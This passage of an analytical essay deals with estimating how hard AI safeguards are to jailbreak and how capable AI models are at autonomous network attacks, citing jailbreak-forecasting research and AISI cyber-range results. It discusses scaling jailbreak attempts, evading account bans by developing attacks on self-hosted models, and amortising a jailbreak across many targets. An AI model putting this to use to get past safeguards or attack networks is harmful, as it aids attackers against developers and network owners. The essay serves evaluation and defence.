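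Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted the results of large attacks from small tests. They defined a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They measured it for every prompt in a test, then looked at how the highest values grew with the number of prompts. If $p$ is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts, then $-\log p$ follows a power law in $n$, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. They fitted this relationship to the ten highest values in the test and extrapolated it to larger $n$.

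For example, the best of 100 prompts might work once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 once in 10,000. The logarithm of the success rate has then shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the best of 10,000 will work about once in 460 tries and the best of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

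This tester would learn very little from the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, it puts the chance of success per attempt below 0.3%, so an attacker with 100,000 attempts could still be nearly certain to succeed. The forecast does better because it uses how close each failure came to success. Records of human testers' hours seldom include comparable information.

The forecasts were fairly accurate. When Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 prompts to predict how well the best of 90,000 would work, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases involving requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. Across all their test sizes, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

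A factor of ten matters a lot to an attacker, who might need 70 attempts or 700 for an even chance of success. Most of the experiments also measured how likely a model was to produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than how likely it was to give a useful answer. A smaller experiment used complete answers, and in three out of four cases the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

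The main objection is that the attackers in these experiments did not adapt. The method assumes that the prompts in a real attack come from the same source as those in the test, only in larger numbers. An attacker who studies the refusals and changes her approach, or who has a new idea, breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that their simulated attacks were at most a thousand times larger than the tests.

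Counting attempts also gives a prompt that took an expert a week to write the same weight as one that a program produced in a second, much as counting hours gives a beginner's hour the same weight as an expert's. Attempts seem a good measure of effort for automated attacks that repeat a known approach, and hours seem better for people trying to invent a new one.

### Costs that the test leaves out

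A test measures the effort it takes to find a jailbreak for the first time. Others can reuse a shared method with almost no effort, so the first attacker's effort is a fair estimate for everyone only if that attacker keeps the method secret or the developer fixes the weakness quickly.

Account bans, by contrast, make an attack more expensive than it appears in a test without them. Suppose a developer suspends an account after 50 blocked prompts and a new account costs an attacker $10. An attack with 100,000 blocked prompts would need 2,000 accounts, which cost $20,000. Authorized testers, whose accounts stay open, would miss nearly all of this cost.

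But an attacker can avoid some of the effort that bans add. She might develop her method on a model she runs herself, where nobody can ban her, and use only the finished version on the guarded model. This may fail, because methods do not always transfer between models. Measuring how much effort bans add requires leaving them on during some of the tests.

Updates make old test hours less useful. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair to a program can introduce a new fault, which could be arbitrarily bad. They saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Suppose that testers spend 1,000 clean hours on a set of safeguards, the developer changes them, and the testers spend another fifty clean hours. The upper limit on the hazard is about 0.3% an hour if the earlier hours still count, and 6% if they don't.

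Most changes are small, so the earlier test hours probably still provide some evidence about the current system. They provide less after a new model or classifier is introduced. Repeated repair also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military command system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold.

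Models with openly released weights limit how much safeguards on other models can raise an attacker's costs. An attacker will choose the cheapest model that can give the help she wants, which may be an open one with its safeguards removed. If a jailbreak of a guarded model costs $15,000 and an equally capable open model appears the next year, the $15,000 figure stops mattering to her, even if it is still correct.

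The delay before that happens varies by skill and is hard to predict. In the Institute's tests of hacking ability, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on one measure, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The Institute said its tests might slightly understate what open models can do.

### AI systems as attackers

AI models can now carry out some attacks without a person. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which models attack computer networks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete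 it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from the earlier version's 3 to the newer version's 6 could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second network that no model had finished before.

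By December, AI models had solved a much harder network, Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gave the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

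The rule for clean tests also applies to perfect scores. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that its chance of success in this setting is at least 78%.

#### Sixty hours without a breach

All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs succeeded, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes and the median in 15.4 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded sixty hours of attack without a breach.

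Under a constant hazard, those sixty hours would have implied a median effort of at least 14 hours. The true median was barely above that, so a more optimistic estimate would have been too high. The hazard may not have been constant, however. If it had been, with the same median, there would have been only about a 6% chance that none of the twelve runs finished within 5.3 hours. A hazard that starts near zero and then rises makes sense for an attack with many steps, because the attacker must complete the earlier steps before the last one. Twelve runs are too few to settle the matter, but they are a reason to be wary of short tests.

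#### Hours, tokens and dollars

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Hours are the least useful of these figures because an attacker can run many copies at once. Going by these results, an attacker who started twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra together and stopped them all when the first succeeded would get in after about five hours instead of fifteen and pay roughly $600 instead of $168.

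Money works better as a common unit, as long as the total includes failed attempts. The Decoder reported that an attempt on The Last Ones with a budget of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that cost $85 per attempt and succeeded three times in ten would cost $283 per success. One that cost $1.19 per attempt would be cheaper per success even if it succeeded only once in 200 attempts, but a low price doesn't help if the model never succeeds.

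Results also depend on the budget. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that models kept improving on The Last Ones as their budgets grew. *Beyond Success Rate* plots models' success on a set of hacking problems against a limit on spending per problem, and success climbed steadily with spending. This gives the chance of a breach as a function of effort, a curve the student experiments could not produce. Claude Fable 5 is missing from the plot because it refused to attempt the problems, and such safeguards add to an attacker's effort.

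AISI had switched off the safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, but an attacker using the model as an ordinary customer would first have to get past them. If, for example, this takes 100 hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour, it costs $20,000. That is far more than the $168 if the attacker targets one network, but it adds only $20 per network if the jailbreak lasts long enough to attack 1,000. Safeguards on AI models therefore now help protect ordinary computer networks, and how much they help depends on how quickly developers notice and fix jailbreaks.

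#### What the simulations leave out

Real attacks may be harder than these tests. Neither Zero Energy nor The Last Ones had active defenders. In Zero Energy, AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, and a network configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. In The Last Ones, models were not penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI called its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported, and thought that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

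The evidence also doesn't show that AI attackers are as good at finding jailbreaks as at breaking into networks. OpenAI's automated searches do find jailbreaks, but those programs had access to the company's internal safeguard policies. Still, a search that takes an expert fifty hours may not need an expert a year later.

#### Why an expert-hour needs a date

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost sixfold growth per year, and the next two leading models were ahead of the trend. The human times are uncertain because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

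A figure of 20 expert-hours for an attack may stay accurate for years, but its meaning for a network's owner changes. In 2024, it meant an attacker had to find an expert or become one. By late 2026, it could mean she needed access to the right model and a few hundred dollars. The figure should come with a date and a list of the tools the attackers in the test had, including their AI models and budget.

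RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes the kind of experiment needed to adjust an old figure in expert-hours to account for AI help. The randomised trial tested how much access to AI helped 157 people with limited skills on hacking challenges. But it ended in January 2026, before any of the models that completed AISI's networks came out, so even a precise conversion factor from it would already be out of date.

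### What a defensible estimate would report

Suppose a developer hires sixty testers to attack the exact model version it plans to release. Each works alone for up to fifty hours, with bans and monitoring switched on, and none finds a universal jailbreak. The developer can report with 95% confidence that an attacker like these testers has at most a 5% chance of success within fifty hours. The developer must assume that the testers were independent and all worked the full fifty hours, but doesn't need to assume anything about how the hazard rate changes over time.

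For an attacker who spends 200 hours, the developer would have to give a range. The limit is 10% if the hazard falls as described above, 18% if it is constant and 55% if it rises in proportion to effort. Publishing only the 18% figure would hide the assumption of a constant hazard. If the 200-hour attacker matters most, the developer should say so and pay for some longer tests.

The report would also have to describe the testers' skills, what they knew about the safeguards, which AI models and other tools they had, and what counted as success. It would list each person's hours, including those of anyone who gave up early, because a total of 3,000 hours could come from sixty people or from six. For automated attacks, it would give the number of attempts, the spending and, if possible, how close the failed attempts came to succeeding. For each breach, it would give the time taken and whether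 the developer then changed the safeguards.

The developer should keep the test results separate from any estimate of how many attackers there are and how long they will persist, as Littlewood and colleagues proposed. A reader who disagrees with that estimate can then still use the results.

Finally, the estimate should lapse if the safeguards change substantially, if someone publishes a jailbreak, or if a developer releases a stronger AI model that attackers could use or an open model that offers the same help without safeguards. British officials think that open models may in 2027 match the hacking ability seen in the Zero Energy tests, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. An estimate of what it costs to get hacking help from a guarded model, published at the end of 2026, might therefore be useful for only a few months.
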